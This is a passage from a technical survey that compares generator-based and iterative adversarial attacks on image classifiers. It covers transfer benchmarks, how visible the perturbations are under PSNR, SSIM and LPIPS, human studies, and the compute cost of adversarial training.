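None of the losses above use the victim model during training. Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN in a setting where the user can see the victim's outputs but not its weights. They trained a second network to imitate those outputs, a process known as distillation, and used this copy as the surrogate. In static distillation, the copy is trained only on clean images and then stays fixed. Its outputs may differ considerably from the victim's on perturbed images, so dynamic distillation alternates between training the generator and updating the copy on the victim's outputs for the newly perturbed images. Static distillation gave success rates of 30.7%, 66.6% and 87.3% on three MNIST models, and only 10.3% and 13.3% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Dynamic distillation raised these to between 90.1% and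 94.0% on MNIST, and to 78.5% and 81.8% on CIFAR-10. The dynamic figures aren't comparable with the transfer results above, because training uses the victim's outputs throughout.

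## Measuring transfer against iterative attacks

The first generators transferred poorly between classifiers. Baluja and Fischer's ATN, trained against one MNIST classifier, succeeded on 82.5% of images against that classifier but only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. Training against three classifiers together raised its success on unseen ones. Poursaeed and colleagues saw a similar drop on ImageNet, where their universal patterns for VGG-16, made under an L2 budget, changed 93.9% of VGG-16's predictions but 52.2% of ResNet-152's.

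Iterative attacks also become much weaker on models other than the surrogate, so these drops don't show which kind of attack transfers better. That comparison requires results for both kinds on the same unseen models, which papers on generators often don't report. For example, Nakka and Salzmann compare LTP with GAP, CDA and a universal attack, but not with a per-image iterative attack.

### The 2026 benchmark

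The benchmark by Wang and colleagues has results for both trained generators and iterative attacks. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs resized to 224×224, and every L∞ attack has a budget of 16 grey levels. The untargeted iterative attacks take ten steps, normally of 1.6 grey levels each, which is just enough to reach the full budget. The attacks are tested on 13 models: four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. The success rate is the share of images that a model misclassifies after the attack.

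The table groups the results by type of model. Of the improved iterative attacks, GRA averages gradients from points near the current image, MEF searches for perturbations that still work after small changes, and OPS uses many random transformations. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. GE-AdvGAN is a version of AdvGAN that edits the gradients used in training. The benchmark lists CDA as CDTP.

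| Attack | Kind | ResNet-50 | 3 other convolutional networks | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Iterative | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM (with momentum) | Iterative | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| GRA | Iterative | 97.5% | 83.3% | 63.0% | 56.6% | 67.9% |
| MEF | Iterative | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| DRA | Iterative, fine-tuned surrogate | 94.3% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
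| OPS | Iterative | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| dSVA | Generator | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| CDA | Generator | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| LTP | Generator | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |

LTP beats I-FGSM by 47 points and MI-FGSM by 37. Of about a hundred other untargeted attacks in the benchmark, only five have a higher overall average: MEF, DRA, OPS, L2T (76.4%) and LL2S (75.6%), which uses a transformer as its surrogate. GE-AdvGAN scores just below VMI-FGSM (52.7%), an older iterative attack that corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points.

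The iterative attacks in the table range from 27.7% to 91.2%, so "better than iterative attacks" means little unless the attacks are named. Wang and colleagues report that several newer attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, do worse than VMI-FGSM, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Beating one of these newer attacks is therefore a weak test of a generator.

LTP's advantage is clearest on convolutional networks, where it scores slightly higher than OPS. On transformers it averages 78.9%, but its scores range from 53.5% on ViT to 98.4% on Visformer. That average is far above the 15.5% that *NAT* measured for LTP on seven transformers. The two figures don't contradict each other, because *NAT* used a perturbation budget of 10, a generator trained against VGG-16, and different victim models. But neither figure reliably predicts how well LTP will do on another transformer.

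BFA, an iterative attack, achieves some of LTP's strength without a generator. Like LTP, it disturbs the surrogate's internal features; it weakens those specific to the surrogate and strengthens those that other models are more likely to use. It averages about 71% overall, 90.4% on the three unseen convolutional networks and 73.5% on the transformers. BFA is the closest iterative counterpart to LTP in the benchmark, and LTP leads it by about 9 points on the convolutional networks and 5 on the transformers. Most of LTP's 47-point lead over I-FGSM may therefore come from the kind of loss, and a smaller part from training a network on many images.

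### Which model were the generators trained on?

Wang and colleagues say they generate adversarial examples on ResNet-50 unless otherwise specified. They repeat this in the captions for the other single-surrogate attacks, but they don't name a surrogate in the caption for the generators, and there are reasons to doubt that the surrogate was always ResNet-50.

The multi-step gradient-based attacks all fool ResNet-50 on at least 95% of images. GE-AdvGAN fools it on 68.1%, dSVA on 68.0%, and ADA, a generator that also disturbs the surrogate's attention maps, on 71.7%. All three do 18 to 22 percentage points better on VGG-16. This is expected for dSVA, which is designed to use DINO and MAE as surrogates, with ResNet-50 only as a victim. For GE-AdvGAN and ADA, it suggests that the generators were trained against a different surrogate, or against a ResNet-50 with different weights. This isn't proof,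 because VGG-16 is easy to fool and DRA also does slightly better on it than on ResNet-50.

LTP scores between 98.4% and 99.8% on all four convolutional networks, so its surrogate can't be identified from the scores. But Nakka and Salzmann trained their ImageNet generators against VGG-16, ResNet-152, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and SqueezeNet. If the benchmark used weights from that set, LTP's generator was never trained against ResNet-50. The benchmark's code is public, so users can check which weights each generator loads and how they were trained before relying on the comparison.

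One way around the problem is to leave out all four convolutional networks and average over the other nine models, which are less likely to have served as a surrogate. LTP then scores 64.4%, MEF 69.7% and OPS 87.7%. GRA scores 59.5% and CDA 57.2%, whereas CDA is ahead of GRA in the full average. LTP's position is therefore fairly stable, but whether CDA beats GRA depends on the choice of victim models.

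Wu and colleagues measured an average fooling rate of 79.5% for dSVA on twelve victim models at a budget of 10. The benchmark uses a larger budget, yet dSVA averages only 68.8% on the eight undefended models. The gap may be due to the different victims and success measure, or to a difference in the generator's training. It would be premature to conclude from this row that dSVA is weaker than LTP.

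### Where the lead disappears

LTP does little better than plain I-FGSM on the benchmark's adversarially trained classifier, with scores of 41.1% and 39.7%, a difference of 14 images out of 1,000. The results on the other defences are very different.

| Defence | I-FGSM | LTP | MEF | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT (adversarial training) | 39.7% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 70.8% |
| RS (randomised smoothing) | 26.2% | 29.4% | 41.2% | 85.7% |
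| DiffPure | 8.7% | 26.0% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| NRP | 42.3% | 69.8% | 81.6% | 86.4% |
| HGD | 5.9% | 97.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to clean the image before the classifier sees it. HGD's denoiser gives almost no protection against LTP, and its results tend to follow those on undefended convolutional networks, so it is a poor test of whether an attack works on robust models. (ADA's score on HGD, 1.4%, is lower even than I-FGSM's, although ADA fools the undefended convolutional networks on about four images in five. Anyone quoting ADA's average should check that figure first.)

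The 41.1% also overstates LTP's strength on the adversarially trained model, because the success rate counts every misclassified image, including those the model would get wrong without an attack. Nakka and Salzmann avoid this by reporting how far each attack raises the error rate. The next table shows their results at a budget of 16, with SqueezeNet as the surrogate.

| Defended classifier | Error on clean images | Added by GAP | Added by CDA | Added by LTP |
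|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 19.5% | 33.1 points | 31.4 points | 43.9 points |
| Random resizing and padding | 21.0% | 26.7 points | 26.5 points | 32.7 points |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 24.6% | 27.2 points | 25.6 points | 33.7 points |
| Feature denoising | 51.1% | 4.2 points | 4.1 points | 7.1 points |
| PGD training | 53.7% | 5.8 points | 5.4 points | 3.3 points |

Measured as in the benchmark, LTP's success rate on the PGD-trained classifier would be 57.0%, compared with 53.7% without any attack. The benchmark's adversarially trained classifier is a different model and probably has a lower clean error rate, because the lowest success rate of any attack on it is 38.4%. If its clean error rate is 38%, LTP adds about 3 points and I-FGSM about 2.

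Nakka and Salzmann conclude that none of the generators succeeds against PGD training or feature denoising. They add that both defences have too high an error on clean images for practical use. This is a fair criticism of the defences, but it doesn't help someone who has to test one.

DRA's 70.8% shows that perturbations from a surrogate can fool the adversarially trained model. DRA and I-FGSM both start from ResNet-50, but DRA first fine-tunes it so that its gradients follow the directions in which real images of a class become more or less likely. The surrogate therefore seems to matter more here than the choice between a generator and an iterative attack. Training LTP's generator against the same fine-tuned ResNet-50 would make sense, but the benchmark doesn't combine different types of attack.

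### A new architecture

The victim architecture, the images or the task may change between a generator's training and testing. Nakka and Salzmann tested LTP under all three kinds of change.

In the architecture test, LTP's average fooling rate on unseen models was 86.8%, compared with 73.5% for GAP. The rates varied widely by victim model. LTP generators trained on the other four surrogates fooled VGG-16 on 98.3% of images but Inception-v3 on only 69.6%. For GAP, the figures were 91.1% and 51.6%. Leaving out Inception-v3 would raise GAP's average from 73.5% to about 79%, so averages over different sets of victims aren't directly comparable.

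Victim models from the surrogate's family are also an easy test. Within the ResNet family, LTP's average lead shrank to 1.7 points over CDA and 6.4 over GAP. In the DenseNet family, its lead over GAP was almost zero on DenseNet-121, the surrogate, and grew to 6.3 points on the much deeper DenseNet-201. Testing only on models closely related to the surrogate would have hidden much of the difference between the losses.

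SCGA brought a smaller improvement in this test, lowering the ImageNet models' accuracy by only about 1 point when added to BIA.

### New images

In the image test, Nakka and Salzmann still trained the generators against ImageNet classifiers, but on comics, paintings or chest X-rays, and then attacked ImageNet photographs. The averages below cover the four unseen models for each of the five surrogates.

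| Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.2 million) | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |
| Comics (40,000) | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| Paintings (80,000) | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
| Chest X-rays (about 10,000) | 37.8% | 37.2% | 56.7% |

(The paper's own averages for the last three rows are higher, 90.8% for LTP with comics for instance, because they include the surrogate. Its ImageNet average leaves the surrogate out, so the two can't be compared directly.)

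LTP loses less than 2 points with paintings, while GAP loses 7. LTP gains slightly with comics. All three methods drop sharply with X-rays, though LTP still leads the other two by about 19 points.

The subject of the training images mattered more than their number. In a separate experiment with SqueezeNet as the surrogate, all three methods improved little beyond about 5,000 ImageNet images. When Nakka and Salzmann replaced the ImageNet surrogate with a classifier of chest X-rays, LTP reached 71.9% with 10,000 paintings and 70.7% with 80,000. With 10,000 X-rays, it reached only 60.4%, even though the surrogate had learned to classify X-rays. Training images that resemble the test images seem to help more than images from the surrogate's own domain.

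Jeong and colleagues tested generators trained on ImageNet against classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. Adding SCGA to BIA improved the attack by 4 points on these classifiers, compared with about 1 point on ImageNet models, but this test changes the victim model as well as the images.

An iterative attack computes its gradients on the image under attack and has no training images, so this kind of mismatch can't weaken it. The surrogate may not have been trained on similar images, but that handicaps both kinds of attack. Users with unusual images, such as scans or satellite pictures, therefore have a particular reason to run an iterative baseline before trusting a generator trained on ImageNet.

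### A new task

To test transfer between tasks, Nakka and Salzmann used generators trained against image classifiers to attack four object detectors on 4,952 test images. The detectors were versions of SSD, a standard design, each built on a different network. Mean average precision measures how well a detector finds and labels objects, on a scale from 0 to 100. It was 62.7 without an attack, and the table shows its value under attack at a perturbation budget of 16. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

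| Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14.5 | 14.4 | 9.3 |
| Comics | 22.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
| Paintings | 21.2 | 19.8 | 10.5 |

Changing the training images at the same time hardly affected LTP but made GAP and CDA much weaker. LTP's performance also depended on the surrogate. When trained on ImageNet, LTP reduced precision to 5.0 with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate but only to 14.5 with Inception-v3, where GAP did slightly better at 13.0. CDA also slightly outperformed LTP with VGG-16.

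SCGA's results on new tasks are mixed. Jeong and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks and two object detectors. The segmentation score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. For both tasks, a lower score again means a stronger attack.

| Task | No attack | BIA, ResNet generator | + SCGA | BIA, U-Net generator | + SCGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 74.1 | 24.8 | 23.4 | 26.8 | 23.4 |
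| Object detection | 61.7 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 25.7 | 23.9 |

SCGA improves the attacks by 3.4 and 1.8 points with a U-Net generator. These gains are larger than with the usual ResNet generator and are enough to remove the U-Net's disadvantage. The choice of generator architecture may therefore matter less with a better training method, though two networks per task are a small sample.

The results show that generators trained on classifiers can badly degrade detectors' performance, and that LTP usually does so more than GAP. They don't show whether MEF or OPS would degrade it even more than the generators do, because neither set of experiments includes an iterative attack on the new task and the 2026 benchmark tests only image classifiers.

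Such a baseline is easy to build, even though the detector's images have no ImageNet labels. An iterative attack can use the surrogate's prediction on the clean image as the label and try to move away from it. It can also maximise LTP's feature distance separately for each image, which needs no label. Using the same surrogate layer and loss for LTP and the iterative attack would isolate the effect of the generator.

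### Controls for a fair comparison

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing different kinds of attack because they can often be combined. Someone choosing between a generator and an iterative attack still has to compare them, but can at least keep the rest of the experiment the same.

Both attacks need the same surrogate with the same weights, because two sets of weights for the same architecture can behave quite differently. The torchvision library's newer ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, and Wang and colleagues recommend using them. A downloaded generator may have been trained against the older weights. If the iterative attack uses the newer ones, the comparison mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the attack. Either retraining the generator against the newer weights or running the iterative attack on the generator's original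 surrogate solves this.

If the generator was trained against several models, the iterative attack should target all of them too. In the benchmark, the basic attack on four convolutional networks together succeeded on 54.4% of images across the transformers, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. A generator trained on two surrogates could easily beat a single-surrogate iterative attack just because it used an extra surrogate.

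The generator should be trained and tested at the same budget, ε. A generator with a final clip will run at any ε, but one trained at 10 may not make good use of a budget of 16. Images from both attacks should also be saved in an ordinary format before the test, as Wang and colleagues advise, because many papers test floating-point values that such formats cannot store. PNG only rounds each value to a whole grey level. JPEG also compresses the image, which can remove some of the perturbation's fine detail, so both attacks should use the same format.

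The simplest way to measure the success rate is to use only images that the victim classifies correctly before the attack, though victims that differ in accuracy will then have slightly different test sets. The alternative is to keep all the images and report the clean error rate next to each result, as Nakka and Salzmann do for defended models. Fooling rates from one paper should never go in the same column as misclassification rates from another.

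The generator shouldn't have trained on any test image, and its training set should be described along with the result. An iterative attack has no training set, but DRA does because its surrogate has to be fine-tuned. Comparing DRA with a generator on running time alone would ignore the training that both require.

The comparison should also count the compute for each step. If a transfer attack averages gradients from 20 altered copies of the image, ten steps take 400 forward and backward passes through the classifier. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, one pass through the usual ResNet generator takes about as much compute as 6.5 of these passes, so the iterative attack takes about 60 times as much compute per image as the generator. A generator trained with a single pass over ImageNet would then save compute overall after about 69,000 images, compared with 2 million when it replaces ten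 plain gradient steps. This makes a generator much more attractive as a substitute for an expensive transfer attack than for PGD, provided it fools about as many unseen models.

Extra steps can weaken an iterative attack's transfer, so a user should try several step counts on one held-out model and fix the number before testing on the victim models. The user can choose the generator's layer and loss on the same held-out model, so that neither attack gets more tuning than the other.

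Reasonable baselines would be MI-FGSM, because it needs little compute and is widely reported, and at least one of MEF, L2T and OPS. Plain I-FGSM is useful mainly for showing how much of a result comes from the victim's own errors. The victims should include convolutional networks from other families, transformers and an adversarially trained model, with a separate average for each group.

A small lead can be due to chance. With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 3 points, and with the 5,000 that Nakka and Salzmann used, it is about 1.4. Because both attacks use the same images, it is better to estimate the uncertainty of the gap directly, by repeatedly drawing 1,000 images at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the gap each time. This doesn't account for randomness in the generator's training, so a lead of 2 or 3 points should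 also hold up when the user retrains the generator from different starting weights.

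## Measuring how visible the perturbations are

Giving attacks the same L∞ budget makes a comparison of their strength fair, because robust accuracy depends only on whether some perturbation within the budget fools the classifier. However, the resulting images may not look equally natural. A user who needs adversarial photographs that pass as ordinary ones also has to measure how visible the changes are, and the usual metrics sometimes disagree.

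### Why the same budget can look different

The L∞ norm records only the largest change to any pixel value. Changing a single value by 10 grey levels gives the same norm as changing all 150,528 values of a 224×224 image by 10. The L2 distance separates these two cases. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a typical change per value, which many papers convert to a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

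$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMS}}.$$

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the RMS adds 6 dB. Since the RMS can't exceed ε, every L∞ budget has a minimum PSNR, which is 28.1 dB at ε = 10 and 24.0 dB at ε = 16.

L2 distance and PSNR ignore how the changes are arranged. Brightening a whole photograph by 10 levels looks like a slightly longer exposure, while raising and lowering neighbouring pixels by 10 adds visible grain. The structural similarity index, SSIM, tells them apart by comparing small patches of the two images:

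$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu\mu'+C_1)(2s+C_2)}{(\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1)(\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average brightness of the original and altered patch, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are their variances, and $s$ is the covariance between the two patches. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale, prevent division by near-zero values. Identical patches score 1, and the image's score is the average over all patches.

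The table shows the formula's results for two patches, sky and grass, each with an average brightness of 128. The standard deviation of the pixel values is 2 in the sky and 40 in the grass. The fine pattern has equal numbers of +10s and −10s, unrelated to the patch's texture.

| Patch | +10 everywhere | Fine pattern of ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth sky | 0.997 | 0.40 |
| Grass | 0.997 | 0.97 |

All four changes have an L∞ norm of 10 and a PSNR of 28.1 dB, but only the grain in the sky scores badly. This fits ordinary experience, since noise is harder to see against texture. However, averaging over patches can hide local damage. If a tenth of the image scores 0.4 and the rest is untouched, the average is still 0.94.

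LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares the features that a trained network computes from the two images:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}=\sum_\ell \frac{1}{P_\ell}\sum_p \big\|w_\ell\odot\big(\hat\phi_\ell(x)_p-\hat\phi_\ell(x')_p\big)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $\hat\phi_\ell(x)_p$ is the feature vector at position $p$ of layer $\ell$, scaled to length 1, and $P_\ell$ is the number of positions in that layer. The channel weights $w_\ell$ come from fitting the score to people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a more visible difference.

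LPIPS usually compares images using features from an image classifier such as AlexNet or VGG-16. Generators such as LTP and BIA are trained to disturb this kind of feature, so LPIPS may overstate how visible their perturbations are. Scores also depend on which network supplies the features, so scores from different networks aren't comparable.

### Full budgets and smallest changes

Training under a hard limit doesn't reward smaller perturbations, so a generator tends to use most of the allowed size on every image. Jeong and colleagues' measurements for SCGA show this. The generators in the table below were trained on VGG-16 at ε = 10, and the RMS column is calculated from the PSNR.

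| Generator | PSNR | Implied RMS change | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 29.1 dB | 8.9 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| LTP | 29.1 dB | 8.9 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| BIA | 28.1 dB | 10.1 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| GAMA | 28.6 dB | 9.5 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| PDCL-Attack | 28.7 dB | 9.4 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The typical change is 89% or more of the maximum. BIA's is just above the maximum, so the PSNR calculation must differ in some detail. CDA and LTP have the same PSNR, but LTP has the higher LPIPS. This would be expected if a loss on the surrogate's features inflates LPIPS, though LTP's patterns may also be easier to see. Adding SCGA to these generators barely changed the scores. The largest effect on LPIPS was a rise from 0.47 to 0.49 for LTP.

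The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so images near a class boundary get tiny perturbations and only difficult images get large ones. PGD can also keep its changes small by stopping early. If it starts from the clean image and succeeds after two steps of 1.6 levels, no pixel has changed by more than 3.2 levels.

A user with access to the classifier can give a generator some of this flexibility by multiplying each perturbation by a factor between 0 and 1 and searching for the smallest factor that still fools the classifier. Bisection finds this factor to within 1/128 in seven forward passes. If a factor of 0.3 is enough for an image, its PSNR rises by 10.5 dB. This method suits white-box tests, but in a transfer test the reduced perturbation only just fools the surrogate and will often fail on the victim.

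### What ATNs give up for success

ATNs have no hard limit on the size of the perturbation, so the weight β on the distance from the original image controls how much they alter it. Lowering β raised the success of all three ATNs that Baluja and Fischer trained on MNIST.

| ATN | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional and fully connected layers | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
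| Convolutional and deconvolution layers | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

The digits differed more from the originals as β fell, and Baluja and Fischer illustrate this loss of quality with samples. At β = 0.005, most digits kept their shape and the large empty areas stayed empty, but patches of the light strokes turned dark. β doesn't measure visibility, since two networks with the same β can change an image by different amounts.

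Another of their experiments shows that a success rate can be misleading without a check on image quality. They passed 1,000 digits through ten ATNs, one for each target digit. When each ATN received the original image, all ten succeeded on 283 digits. When each ATN instead received the previous one's output, all ten succeeded on 741, but by the ninth step most of the digits were severely degraded and usually unrecognisable. Each network had faded the original digit a little more, which made it easier for the next one to succeed.

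On ImageNet, replacing a whole-image generator's deconvolution layers with ordinary resizing removed the checkerboard patterns but left the images too smooth. In one attack, a whole-image generator added orange specks to a dog's face, which made the classifier classify the image as a volcano.

The perturbation networks concentrated their changes in the corners or along the edges, so their images can have a good average SSIM or PSNR even though the damage is easy to see. A map of SSIM by patch, or the lowest patch score, would reveal it.

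### AdvGAN's human study

Xiao and colleagues made adversarial versions of 100 photographs at 299×299 pixels, each aimed at a random wrong class, and all 100 fooled Inception-v3. Crowd workers saw an original next to its adversarial version for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic image. Fifty workers made 500 choices, about five per pair, and chose the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

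The result rules out an obvious loss of realism in most pairs, but not a smaller one. With 500 independent choices, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be as low as 45%. (The published margin of 1.96 points is smaller than even the standard error of 2.2 points.) If workers recognise the altered image in some pairs and guess in the rest, a rate of 45% would mean that they recognise it in a tenth of the pairs. Five choices per pair are too few to tell whether a handful of images look bad. Asking workers which image is "more realistic" also doesn't test whether they can tell which one was altered, because a change can be easy to see and still look natural.

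The budget matters even more, because the L∞ bound was 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. The lowest possible PSNR is then 40 dB, compared with 28 dB at ε = 10. Almost any perturbation that small would be hard to spot in two seconds. Xiao and colleagues didn't show workers PGD images at the same bound, so the study doesn't show that the discriminator was responsible for the result. It also doesn't show how visible AdvGAN perturbations are at a budget of 8 or 16.

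### How much success a smaller budget costs

Most of the transfer results for generators come from budgets of 10 or 16, four to six times AdvGAN's budget. Jeong and colleagues trained BIA with SCGA only at ε = 10, then tested it at five budgets. In the table, success is the percentage of images that the victim classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The middle three columns are averages over the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, which classified 90.9% of clean images correctly.

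| Test budget | Accuracy left | Success | Accidental corrections | Success on ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 89.9% | 1.9% | 9.3% | 3.3% |
| ε = 4 | 85.0% | 7.9% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| ε = 8 | 60.1% | 30.9% | 12.0% | 32.7% |
| ε = 10 | 47.1% | 49.0% | 9.7% | 44.0% |
| ε = 16 | 23.0% | 75.2% | 5.6% | 62.9% |

(The 30.9% at ε = 8 doesn't fit the accuracy in the same row, which implies a success rate of about 35%.)

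Raising the budget from 4 to 16 makes the attack more than nine times as successful on unfamiliar images, but lowers the smallest possible PSNR by 12 dB. At budgets close to the one in AdvGAN's human study, the attack rarely works on an unseen model. That study and the success rates at ε = 16 therefore don't together show that generators can fool unseen models invisibly. A generator trained at ε = 4 might succeed more than 7.9% of the time, since this one was trained at a larger budget.

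The accidental correction rate is the share of originally wrong predictions that the attack corrects. It peaks at ε = 4, perhaps because a weak perturbation mostly moves borderline images between similar classes, and some land on the correct one. Stronger perturbations push more images towards unrelated classes.

Jeong and colleagues subtract the 8% success rate at ε = 4 from the 14% correction rate and report a net gain of 6% in correct predictions. This is wrong because the two rates have different denominators. Of 10,000 clean images, the classifiers get about 9,085 right and 915 wrong. The attack spoils 7.9% of the correct predictions, or 718, and corrects 14.4% of the wrong ones, or about 131. The net loss of almost 590 correct predictions lowers accuracy from 90.9% to 85.0%, which matches the table. Even at ε = 2, accuracy is lower than on clean images. These results therefore don't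 support the suggestion that defenders could use weak perturbations that raise the correction rate.

### Diffusion-based attacks

Some attacks keep an adversarial image looking natural by using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. DiffAttack, for example, changes the model's internal code for the photograph until the resulting image fools the surrogate, while keeping the model's attention maps close to those of the clean image to preserve the layout. It optimises each image separately, so it is much slower than a trained generator.

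DiffAttack also transfers less well than LTP, averaging 48.2% compared with 75.1% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who attribute this to DiffAttack prioritising perturbations that people can't see. However, it beats LTP against the adversarially trained classifier (45.7% to 41.1%), randomised smoothing (39.7% to 29.4%) and DiffPure (34.3% to 26.0%).

In a small visibility study in *Latent Transfer Attack*, eight people saw one image at a time and judged whether it was original or modified. The study used 50 images from each attack and 50 clean ones. The success column gives averages for attacks made on ResNet-50. GI-FGSM is a momentum attack that begins with a few large steps, and P2FA is an iterative attack on the surrogate's features.

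| Images | Judged original | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.5% | – |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 52.2% |
| Latent attack | 19.0% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 83.4% |

DiffAttack and GI-FGSM are about equally successful, but people took DiffAttack's images for originals three times as often. This is good evidence that diffusion can make adversarial images look more natural. DiffAttack's perturbations are still far from invisible, since people took 57% of its images for originals, compared with 91.5% of clean images. The clean-image rate is the right baseline because 50% is only what random answers would score. Eight people are too few for fine distinctions.

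The latent attack appears far stronger than GI-FGSM at the same visibility, but the two did not keep to the same L∞ budget. The latent attack penalises changes beyond ε = 16 but does not prevent them, and its average PSNR is 22.3 dB. Any image within that budget has a PSNR of at least 24.0 dB, so some of the attack's images must have exceeded the limit.

Its scores also show how far the metrics can diverge. Its PSNR is almost 7 dB worse than CDA's at ε = 10, yet its LPIPS is much better, at 0.23 compared with 0.43, though the scores come from different images and possibly different LPIPS networks. Despite the low LPIPS, people judged 81% of its images to be modified. About half of that LPIPS score comes from encoding and decoding the image, which gives 0.12 even for a clean photograph.

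In an ablation in the same paper, smoothing the changes to the code every ten steps improved image quality but made the attack succeed less often. LPIPS fell from 0.37 to 0.20 and SSIM rose from 0.61 to 0.77, while the average success rate fell from 96.8% to 82.0%.

### Comparing at equal success and equal quality

Neither Jeong and colleagues nor *Latent Transfer Attack* compares a trained generator with PGD on SSIM or LPIPS, so a user choosing between them will have to make that comparison. At a single budget, one attack may be both stronger and more visible, so it is better to run both at several budgets and record success and quality each time, as in this invented example.

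| Budget | Generator: success | Generator: LPIPS | PGD: success | PGD: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 45% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.08 |
| ε = 8 | 70% | 0.25 | 97% | 0.20 |
| ε = 12 | 85% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.33 |

To compare quality at equal success, the user fixes a success rate, such as 80%. PGD reaches 80% with an LPIPS of 0.08. The generator reaches it about two thirds of the way from ε = 8 to ε = 12, with an LPIPS of about 0.35. To compare success at equal quality, the user fixes LPIPS instead. At an LPIPS of 0.20, PGD succeeds on 97% of images and the generator on about 62%. Ideally, the user retrains the generator for each ε.

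A few details can change the result:

- The quality scores should cover every attacked image, including failures. Otherwise an attack that works only on images with plenty of texture to hide the noise will look better than it is.
- The worst 5% of scores belong next to the average, since a few badly damaged images are easy to miss.
- Both attacks should be scored at the same resolution, after saving to PNG, with the same LPIPS network. Attacks that rebuild the whole image also need a score for rebuilding it without an attack.

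If SSIM and LPIPS rank the attacks differently, people have to judge which perturbations are more visible. A paired test like AdvGAN's works well if it also includes PGD images at the same success rate and images with random noise at the same perturbation budget. The noise images show whether workers can see any change that small. For each attack, an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 45% from guessing requires about 780 independent choices. These need to come from many workers and images, because repeated choices by one person, or about one photograph, are not independent.

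## Using a generator inside adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a classifier more robust by training it on adversarial examples. Each batch needs new perturbations, because the classifier keeps changing and soon learns to resist the old ones. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 150 epochs (passes over the training set) takes 7.5 million attacks, far more than most robustness tests require. A generator that produces each perturbation in one forward pass could save a lot of computation.

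### Why PGD dominates the cost

Let $w$ be the classifier's weights. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch and then updates the weights once.

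If a forward pass through the classifier again counts as 1 unit of compute, an ordinary weight update takes about 3 units per image, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass. Ten PGD steps add 20 units, so 87% of the compute goes into finding perturbations.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared training times for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget. On two GPUs, ordinary training took 1.2 hours and adversarial training with seven PGD steps took 9.1 hours, about 7.4 times as long. Counting passes predicts a ratio of 5.7. One possible reason for the difference is that some code computes the weight gradients at every PGD step and then discards them, which would raise the predicted ratio to 8.

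### Training the two networks together

Baluja and Fischer suggested training a set of ATNs against a saved checkpoint of the classifier, each for a different target class, and repeating this as training goes on. The classifier would then face a changing mix of attacks. Xiao and colleagues also saw faster adversarial training as a possible use for AdvGAN. The usual design keeps a single generator and trains it alongside the classifier:

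$$\min_w\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[L\big(f_w(x+G_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The classifier can lower this loss by becoming more robust, but also by changing so that the generator no longer finds its weaknesses. Lowering the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the true inner maximum falls. PGD training has the same problem in principle, but PGD follows the current classifier's gradients at every step, whereas the generator depends on what it learned from earlier versions of the classifier.

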